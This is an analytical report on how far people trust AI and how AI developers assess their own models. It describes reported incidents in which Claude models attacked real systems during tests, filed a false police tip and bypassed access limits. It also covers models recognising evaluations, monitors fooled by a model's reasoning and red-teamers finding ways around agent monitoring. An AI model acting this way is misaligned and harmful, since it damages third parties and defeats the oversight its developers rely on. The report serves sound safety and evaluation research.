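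There is some evidence for their optimism. MacDiarmid and colleagues greatly reduced the side effects of reward gaming by changing the model's instructions, and Schoen and colleagues nearly eliminated covert rule-breaking in their tests. Christiano himself thinks that fixing reward gaming and building better automatic graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will help find a solution. The optimists' case therefore depends on whether these methods, or new ones, will still work on models that may be much better at evading them.

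### How common is the fear?

No published survey seems to show how many researchers at leading AI companies fear their own systems. Sacher and colleagues polled Anthropic's staff about AI's abilities and its effects on work, not its dangers.

The closest substitute is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not unusual for the field, although he was talking about a single decade and the survey's main questions set no deadline. Most of these researchers did not work at frontier companies, and they answered before anyone had built the models that alarm Axios' sources.

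It is also hard to tell which way the available testimony is biased. As with the contract raters, the most worried researchers may be the most willing to talk to journalists, while others may keep quiet to protect their jobs or, in this case, their shares. Zarkesh also notes that few people leave Anthropic. Anonymous polls of researchers at several companies, with separate questions about extinction, loss of control and trust in management, would be much more informative than more interviews.

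## Does knowing more about AI make people trust it less?

Knowing more about AI does not generally seem to lower trust in it. Warning people about AI's faults makes them trust it less, at least for a while, but having them use it can make them more positive. Among the general public, people who do well on tests of AI knowledge are often less keen to use AI, but in one large study they also thought it more capable and feared it less. The effect of knowledge is harder to judge among researchers who fear the systems they develop. Their work may have taught them to worry, or they may have chosen it because they were already worried.

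### The certainty trough

Sociologists have studied a similar question about science. In *Certainty and the Public Understanding of Science* (1987), Harry Collins argued that scientific results look more certain to people further from the research. The scientists who run an experiment know about the failed attempts and judgement calls behind the final figure, but most of those details are lost as the result passes into journals, textbooks and television programmes.

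Donald MacKenzie's *The Certainty Trough* (1998) describes how confidence in the accuracy of nuclear missiles varied with people's distance from the research. The engineers and scientists who produced the evidence about accuracy were quite uncertain about it. The most confident people were committed to the missile programme but took the evidence from others. Uncertainty was high again among people alienated from the programme, such as supporters of bomber aircraft. One of them, Barry Goldwater, made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue when he ran for president in 1964. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the confident group in the middle forms a trough. MacKenzie therefore rejects the simple expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it.

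In an AI company, the researchers who train and test a model would be the uncertain producers. Product and sales teams and enthusiastic customers would be in the trough, and opponents of AI would be on the far side. This seems partly right, since a researcher who knows that a model can recognise tests has a reason to doubt its score that the sales team may never hear about. This pattern would also explain why some employees told Axios that executives were out of touch with the risks, since executives get much of their information in summary.

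The theory fits programmers badly. They are committed users of AI, yet in 2025 nearly half of those with more than ten years' experience distrusted its accuracy. Programmers often discover bad code within minutes, whereas the air force could not test-fire nuclear missiles daily to check their accuracy.

Producers and users are also hard to separate. Anthropic's engineers develop Claude and use it to write most of the company's code. Myanna Lahsen had the same difficulty when she observed and interviewed climate modellers, whose models come from many different places. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their models' shortcomings, which suggests that the people closest to a technology can be too confident in it.

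A bigger problem is that the trough deals with only one kind of certainty. Anthropic's staff are far surer than the public that AI will soon be extremely capable, but some of them are very unsure whether anyone can control it. Many opponents of AI are convinced that it is dangerous. MacKenzie's idea therefore works better for a specific claim, such as a company's judgement that a model is safe to release, than for attitudes to AI as a whole. Nobody seems to have asked researchers, product teams, customers and opponents how sure they are of the same safety claim.

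### People who know less are often keener to use AI

The best-known research on public knowledge of AI is *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). Its seven studies mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it. The researchers usually tested people's knowledge with a multiple-choice quiz of 17 or 25 questions. Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more inclined to use it, including all 36 insurance executives whom the researchers asked.

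The correlations below follow from the test statistics in the paper. A negative number means that those who knew more were less receptive.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four positive statements about AI products and companies | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
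| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | The same four statements as in study 1 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | Negative or positive, depending on the task |

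The link is consistent but fairly weak. In studies 2 to 6, quiz scores account for between 0.5% and 10% of the differences in receptivity between people. The figure is much larger in study 1, which compared countries, but that study measured literacy by counting things like AI jobs and coursework in each country instead of using a quiz. Its link also shrank by about 40% once the researchers allowed for differences in human development, and countries with few AI specialists may differ from others in many other ways.

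Tully and colleagues think that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works may be awestruck when it writes a love poem, while someone who knows that it matches patterns is less impressed. In study 4, participants who scored lower on AI knowledge were more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and those who agreed were more receptive to AI. But seeing AI as magical accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link between knowledge and receptivity in that study.

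Study 7 gives the theory better support. The researchers randomly assigned people to rate either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column, or similar tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's facts. Participants who knew less about AI were keener to have it write the column, while those who knew more were keener to have it check the facts. The researchers predicted this because fact-checking doesn't seem very magical. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that people who understand AI are choosier about what they use it for.

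Receptivity is also different from trust. In study 5, people with lower scores rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. Both links were stronger than the link between scores and receptivity. If trust means confidence that AI is capable and won't do harm, this study suggests that people who know more about AI trust it slightly more.

### How well the finding holds up

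In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni recalls that the researchers assumed the result was a mistake, then ran the study again and kept getting the same answer. Longoni calls the work "purely descriptive". The researchers measured what people knew and didn't try to teach them anything, so they can't say that learning about AI would make anyone less receptive.

In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the data from study 3, the only one that asked about past use of real products. The overall link remained, but it came mostly from image generators, website builders, health apps and productivity tools. The estimated chance of never having used one of these rose from 50% among people with very low scores to 82% among those with very high scores. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference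 that could easily be due to chance. The link for writing assistants became statistically significant with the original study's control variables, so it may be real but small.

Careless answers could explain part of this pattern. For each of the less common tools, between 65% and 78% of participants had never used it, so anyone who clicked at random would look like an unusually keen user and would also do badly on the quiz. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Tully and colleagues found the same link in other studies after removing people who failed attention checks.

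We also can't assume the finding applies to people who build AI, since the participants were mostly members of the public. Comparing people who got 10 and 15 quiz answers right reveals little about how a customer differs from someone who has trained a frontier model. Longoni guesses that programmers feel a different kind of magic, which comes from passion for what they are making.

### Warnings lower trust, but that isn't the same as teaching

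Experiments that give people new information are better evidence of how knowledge affects trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about the risks of using language models for health information. The warnings reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, so an average person who read one would be less trusting than about two-thirds of those who hadn't.

That is a sizeable drop, but participants didn't become more confident overall about when to rely on AI. Those who already knew a lot about AI became more confident in their decisions, while those who knew less lost more trust without gaining that confidence. A warning may therefore make the least informed people more suspicious without helping them tell a good answer from a bad one.

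In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), researchers randomly assigned some participants to an interactive lesson in which they played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, this group reported higher AI literacy than a control group. The lesson group's trust fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54. Both groups had read about AI's limitations, which probably explains most of the drop, and learning how a model works seems to have added little.

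Teaching people about AI doesn't necessarily aim to lower their trust. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which lessons led people to rely on a model more selectively, using it when it performed well and holding back when its output was uncertain or flawed. This is close to what Lee and See mean by calibrated trust. The review also describes a survey in which teachers with a deeper understanding of AI saw both more benefits and more reasons for concern. Asking people only how much they trust AI would miss both findings.

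### People who use AI more worry less

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, finds that people with practical experience of an AI application tend to view it more favourably, while the evidence on AI literacy is mixed. In the Anthropic Public Record, which has by far the largest sample, 54% of people who use AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all. Daily users at work were also less likely to worry about becoming dependent on AI and unable to think for themselves (46%, compared with 62% of people who never use it at work).

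Anthropic also looked at the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home. They were less worried than other people about each of the 20 harms on the list, and less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped.

Many of the heaviest users were probably more trusting and more enthusiastic before they ever tried AI, and Anthropic itself thinks this probably explains why they worry less. Their lower worry is therefore weak evidence that experience reassures people. They also trusted every institution in the survey more, including state and local governments, which using a chatbot is unlikely to explain. They were younger and more often male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public.

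People who worry less about becoming dependent on AI aren't necessarily less dependent on it. When Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow, about a third of those who weren't worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a fifth of those who were.

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) show that using AI can itself have some effect on people's views of it. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. The ChatGPT group was then 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it.

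However, using ChatGPT didn't change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. This is some reason to doubt that experience explains the 16-point gap in job worries in Anthropic's survey, although Anthropic asked about a broader fear. The experiment measured attitudes right after a session of about half an hour, so it doesn't show how they might change after a year of daily use, when the novelty has gone and people have seen more mistakes. All the participants also already had ChatGPT accounts.

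### Users notice some failures and miss others

Using AI teaches people mainly about the failures they can see. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 people in the United States scenarios, most based on real incidents, about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in an answer, such as made-up facts, but often missed those that start with the developer's choices. In one scenario, Waso responds with long extracts from a paywalled news article, which points to a problem with how the developer collected its data.

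This could make experienced users too trusting of developers. Someone who has caught hundreds of factual errors may have a good sense of when to check a chatbot's answers, but would have no way to notice that a company's bioweapon filters had stopped running, or that training had rewarded a model for cheating. If the answers improve, the user's trust will probably rise whether or not the safeguards do.

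Li and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. Knowledge and use may therefore affect people's views in opposite ways, which would be a problem for any survey that combines them as "familiarity".

### People choose the work that suits their views

Insiders' attitudes could differ from everyone else's even if working on AI never changed anybody's mind. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 computer science graduates are worried about AI. Of the worried ones, 10% take jobs in AI safety and 2% take jobs making models more capable. Of the other 700, 1% go into safety and 10% into making models more capable. The safety teams would then have 37 members, 81% of them worried, and the other teams would have 76 members, 8% of them worried. Someone comparing the teams might wrongly conclude that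 the work had caused the difference.

The careers of some people at Anthropic give this some support. Joe Carlsmith spent years writing about the dangers of AI before joining the company, and several of its founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety. These people were worried about AI before they worked at Anthropic. Similarly, Pew's AI experts may have been optimistic about AI before they made a career of it.

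But people who work in AI do sometimes change their minds. Shaya Zarkesh came to see the reasoning inside Anthropic differently after leaving. The contract raters who warn their families about AI generally give reasons that come from the job. These accounts don't show how common such changes are.

Resignations can also change survey results. If the most worried employees resign, an annual staff survey will show falling concern even if nobody who stayed became less worried. If enthusiasts left to start their own companies, the survey would show rising concern instead.

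### Which studies could tell the explanations apart?

Four explanations are therefore possible: knowledge lowers trust, use raises it, enthusiasts choose to use and build AI, and worried people choose safety work. A single survey can't separate them. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which looks for a link between AI use and attitudes in Pew's data, acknowledges that the use may have shaped the attitudes or the attitudes may have led to the use.

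Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* describes a survey that did this. People who were initially unsure about AI in healthcare were more likely to see its benefits later if they had tried ChatGPT, even though attitudes in general became slightly more cautious. But people chose for themselves whether to try it, and those who did may already have been growing more positive about AI.

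The most useful experiment on the general public would randomly assign people to one of four groups: lessons on how AI works, regular access to a good model, both, or neither. One version of the lessons would need to explain the technology without dwelling on its faults, because otherwise the researchers couldn't tell the effect of understanding from the effect of a warning. The researchers would also need to follow people for months.

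Researchers can't randomly assign people to work in AI, but they could survey a company's job applicants before hiring and again a year later, including those it turned down. If new members of the safety team were already worried when they applied, and their worry hardly changed, selection would be the better explanation. If they became much more worried than similar applicants who went elsewhere, the work itself would be the more likely cause. The survey would also have to include people who resigned. An independent organisation should probably run the study, since few applicants would tell a prospective employer that they distrust it.

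Any of these studies should also check whether people's trust is justified. Participants could judge a mix of right and wrong answers, or old safety claims by developers, some of which turned out to be false. If a lesson made people doubt the true claims as much as the false ones, it would have lowered their trust without improving their judgement.

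## What can go wrong when a developer assesses its own system?

A developer can publish a misleading assessment of its own system without anybody lying. Its staff choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model, judge what the results mean, and pick what to publish and when. The company has an interest in the outcome at every step.

The resulting faults differ in how much blame they deserve. Deception means publishing something the company knows to be false, or hiding a result to create a false impression. An honest error is a mistake that nobody wanted, such as a bug in a test. Motivated judgement is harder to spot, because people sincerely reach the conclusion that suits them, often by checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. A single mistaken report rarely shows which of these happened, but a series might, since honest errors should make a system look worse about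 as often as better.

### Choosing the tests

A test mostly finds the problems its designers thought of. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests include "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. In a September 2026 reassessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models doing these exercises got into other organisations' real systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful models, uploaded malicious software to the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

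Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. That looks like an honest oversight, and outsiders could easily have made it too. But once a model has passed the usual tests, its developer has little commercial reason to invent a new test that the model might fail.

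Searching through old results raises the same problem. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of runs with internet access, and found a fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, which turned up nothing else as serious. The count of four is much more believable than the original count of three, although it depends on how well Claude can recognise misbehaviour by Claude.

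### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full abilities. Better instructions, better tools and more attempts can all raise a score. For example, a model that succeeds at a difficult task on 10% of attempts has a success rate of about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) if the developer allows 20 independent attempts and counts any success.

Either figure is accurate if the developer explains it. But the developer would like a high score when advertising a coding model and a low one when checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon. An attacker may well be able to try 20 times, so a developer should put at least as much effort into its safety tests as into the benchmarks it advertises.

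More effort won't necessarily help if the model recognises the test. Anthropic's October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, left out the full results of scenarios meant to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains that the model often said it was being tested, and probably recognised the tests at other times without saying so. Anthropic was right not to present these results as reassuring, but publishing them with a warning would arguably have been better, because readers could then have judged the problem for themselves.

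The September reassessment includes newer evidence from Anthropic's simulation of the situation in which Mythos 5 had uploaded the malicious software. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might have stopped in a real one.

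But Mythos 5 had also kept stating that it was in a simulation during the original incident, when it was on the real internet. Anthropic reran the model from various points in that incident and edited the evidence it was given. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. So a model's remark that it is in a test is a reason to distrust the result, but not proof that the model would behave better outside the test.

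### Deciding what counts as dangerous

Even with a good measurement, the developer still has to decide what to do about the result. Suppose a company requires stricter safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more on a test of dangerous abilities. Its new model scores 59, with a standard error of 2 (how much the score would typically vary by chance). With no other evidence, there is about a 31% chance that the true score is above 60. To be 95% sure the model was below the threshold, the company would need a score under about 56.7.

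Either rule is defensible, but a company that hasn't chosen one in advance can pick the convenient one after seeing the result. Motivated judgement seems most likely here, because everyone involved may honestly think they are interpreting a close case.

Developers do sometimes choose caution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. But a company that writes its own rules can also loosen them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends that change as necessary for flexibility.

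### Reporting the best of ten versions

Selective reporting can inflate a score even if every measurement is sound. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all equally good, with a true score of 50. It tests each once, with a standard error of 2, and reports only the best result. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten lies on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

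50 + (1.54 × 2) ≈ 53.1

The developer has gained three points by luck. A fresh test of the winning version would give 50 on average. The inflation grows with the number of versions, though more and more slowly:

| Versions tested | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 51.1 |
| 10 | 53.1 |
| 27 | 54.0 |
| 50 | 54.5 |

In practice some versions are better than others, so choosing the best is a sensible way to develop a product. If the ten versions' true scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 2, the best measured score would average about 54.4 and that version's true score about 52.2, so about half of the apparent improvement would be real. Readers could correct for the other half if the developer published all ten scores, or tested the chosen version again and reported only the second result.

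### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Companies could do something similar on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions there without having to publish all the scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had ten between January and March 2025.

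The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they ran a small experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began investigating it after one of its models seemed to appear too rarely. Working there gave them a motive to find fault with the leaderboard as well as useful inside knowledge.

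LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Cohere itself had tested nine such models in early 2025. LMArena also argued that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can pick its highest score benefits from this random variation.

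LMArena has a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' estimates come from a simulation and are inconsistent. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

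The experiment with identical copies allows a rough check. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high. That error is well below the simulated gains but still enough to move a model up several places. More votes would reduce the error, as LMArena says.

Companies that test more models on the site also collect more of its users' prompts, which they can train on, and new votes would do less to correct this advantage. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Still,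 a company could probably improve its ranking by learning what the site's users like, without making its model much better at anything else.

Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena comes closest to deception. Meta submitted an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and that Meta's interpretation of the rules was not what the site expected (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena didn't accuse Meta of lying, and its statement doesn't show what Meta's staff intended.

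The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a model that Arena tested anonymously before release keeps a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also publishes a list of models it has retired from voting.

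Fresh votes should remove most of the inflation due to luck. But developers may still test several private versions and withdraw them, and Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation to publish every score.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power, a model's risks and how people use it after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

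The fall probably overstates how much more secretive individual companies became, because the third edition added new criteria and assessed some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index also measures how much a company publishes, not whether what it publishes is correct, so a company could earn points for fully describing a badly designed test. Still, a low score is a reason for caution, because readers can't correct for the problems described above without knowing how many versions a company tested and how it tested them.

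### Claude's actions on real websites

Companies also have to decide how to describe their own failures. On 9 October 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts Claude's behaviour into four categories:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
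- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but it did not name the organisations. It said they had asked not to be named and that naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems.

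One of the organisations identified itself. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

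Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic may have detected the tip sooner, since it presumably needed some of that time to investigate. But a false lead can do most of its damage in the first few weeks, and the police could not have known that this one came from a machine.

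Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had already disclosed. The company was probably right about the consequences, since the police had marked the tip as spam. But the department called the delay "unacceptable" and stressed that its cases "involve real victims, grieving families". *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also emphasised the months of silence.

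These judgements are compatible because Anthropic was rating the harm that occurred, whereas the police were also objecting to what the model did and how long they had waited to hear about it. The harm was small partly because of luck. If the model had made up a name and a more detailed story, detectives might have followed it up. A company assessing itself will usually be more comfortable counting actual damage than near misses, even though near misses may be better evidence of what its model will do next.

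Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic acted on the finding by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Did Anthropic walk back its letter to Congress?

A related dispute concerns the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. At the time, the company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the company for a letter to Congress "that it later walked back". According to Mowshowitz, the letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals."

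Anthropic abandoned much of that explanation in September. Its July report had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. Anthropic now concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. Amodei later agreed that the letter was among several things that "could have been handled better".

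"Walked back" is fair about the argument but may suggest a more formal retraction than took place, since there seems to be no public correction addressed to Congress. Anthropic also still holds part of the letter's argument. It thinks the incidents would not have happened if it had isolated the tests properly, and it has found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. Someone could therefore defend the wording about "misaligned goals", but a member of Congress who read it might well have concluded that the models themselves were not the problem, which Anthropic no longer believes.

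A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute makes the original explanation look even weaker. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, so there was no misconfiguration to blame. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Anthropic attributes its July mistake to its haste to disclose the incidents. That is plausible, and there is no sign that the company lied. But it also corrected the number of incidents from three to four, and The Next Web describes the August risk report, which gave a higher estimate of misalignment risk, as a correction of the previous one. All three original mistakes favoured Anthropic, as we would expect if motivated judgement were at work. Still, three cases are too few to prove a pattern, and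 a company may be less likely to announce that it had been too hard on itself.

Automated checks can fail in the same way. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the July incidents. These monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted its reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Another set of monitors, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

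### Why developers' own tests are still valuable

Developers should still assess their own systems, because nobody else has as much access. To find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, Anthropic's researchers reran it from chosen moments, changed its inputs, and examined activity inside the network. They also found that the model was more likely to admit possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

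Developers can also act quickly on what they find. By the end of August, a month after the first disclosure, Anthropic had built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Using outside testers doesn't remove the practical risks, since another organisation had built all four exercises that went wrong.

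Developers sometimes publish findings that hurt them, too. Anthropic released the transcript of Mythos 5's attack so that others could study it. Its researchers have also published work on agentic misalignment in which leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. A company has little reason to invent results like these, so they deserve more belief than a favourable benchmark score. But readers can't tell from them what the company left out, and even a candid company can report only what it has noticed.

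The Next Web reports that in April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes, but by then they had been able to use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous biology requests.

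## Do outside evaluators make developers' claims more believable?

Outside evaluators make a developer's claims somewhat more believable, especially when they can see unpublished evidence and disagree with the company in public. In each of three reviews in 2026, METR questioned part of Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe but accepted the conclusion. But evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation, and the companies decide much of what evaluators may see and publish.

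### How much evaluators can see

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, as NewsGuard did when it counted how often chatbots repeated false claims. Such tests find mistakes that ordinary users would encounter, but they come too late to affect the release and don't cover unreleased models.

Early access lets evaluators test a model before the public gets it. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. Outside groups examined GPT-5's ability to plan laboratory work, attack computer systems and evade oversight, among other things.

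Outside evaluators rarely get much time. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had followed its own policies, or to judge how well aligned the model was. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An outsider's opinion of those scores is useful, but it doesn't confirm that they are right.

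Even an outside evaluator's tests may be too easy. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged, from several kinds of evidence, that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Evaluators who review a company's internal evidence can look for weak reasoning as well as wrong scores. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. Evaluators can use this material to learn about the company as well as the model, but they still depend on the company to hand over the right material.

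Evaluators placed inside a company can look for information the company didn't think to share. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company uses a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

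Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but an exercise at OpenAI supports the argument. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, which nobody could have discovered by testing ChatGPT. OpenAI now monitors these runs for all its most capable models.

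### METR doubted the argument but accepted the conclusion

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR (2026) thought Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in multiple places. It disagreed most with the alignment assessment, the tests Anthropic used to look for behaviour the company did not intend. METR thought the model might have recognised that some of these were tests. It also knew of minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, which suggested the assessment might have missed more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate test recognition and reasoning that conceals bad behaviour more thoroughly.

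METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". There is no contradiction in this. Suppose a catastrophe would require a model to have harmful aims that the tests missed, to be able to act on them unseen, and to get past the company's remaining safeguards. A developer might put the chances at 2%, 10% and 10%, with each figure assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

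0.02 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

A reviewer who thinks the tests are poor might raise the 2% to 10%. The risk would then be 1 in 1,000, which is five times higher but still low. But if a later model had an 80% chance of being able to act unseen, the reviewer's estimate would be 1 in 125. Weak alignment tests are therefore easier to justify while a company's models are not very capable, and become harder to justify as the models improve.

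Anthropic responded to METR with a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed the revision too and expected the public version to resemble it, but recommended that people read its review of the original. That seems right, since anyone who sees only the corrected version can't tell how much the company had to correct. METR (2026) also published two versions of its review of another Anthropic report, on automated research, and again expected Anthropic to update its published report. Outside reviewers can therefore help improve a developer's self-assessment as well as judge it.

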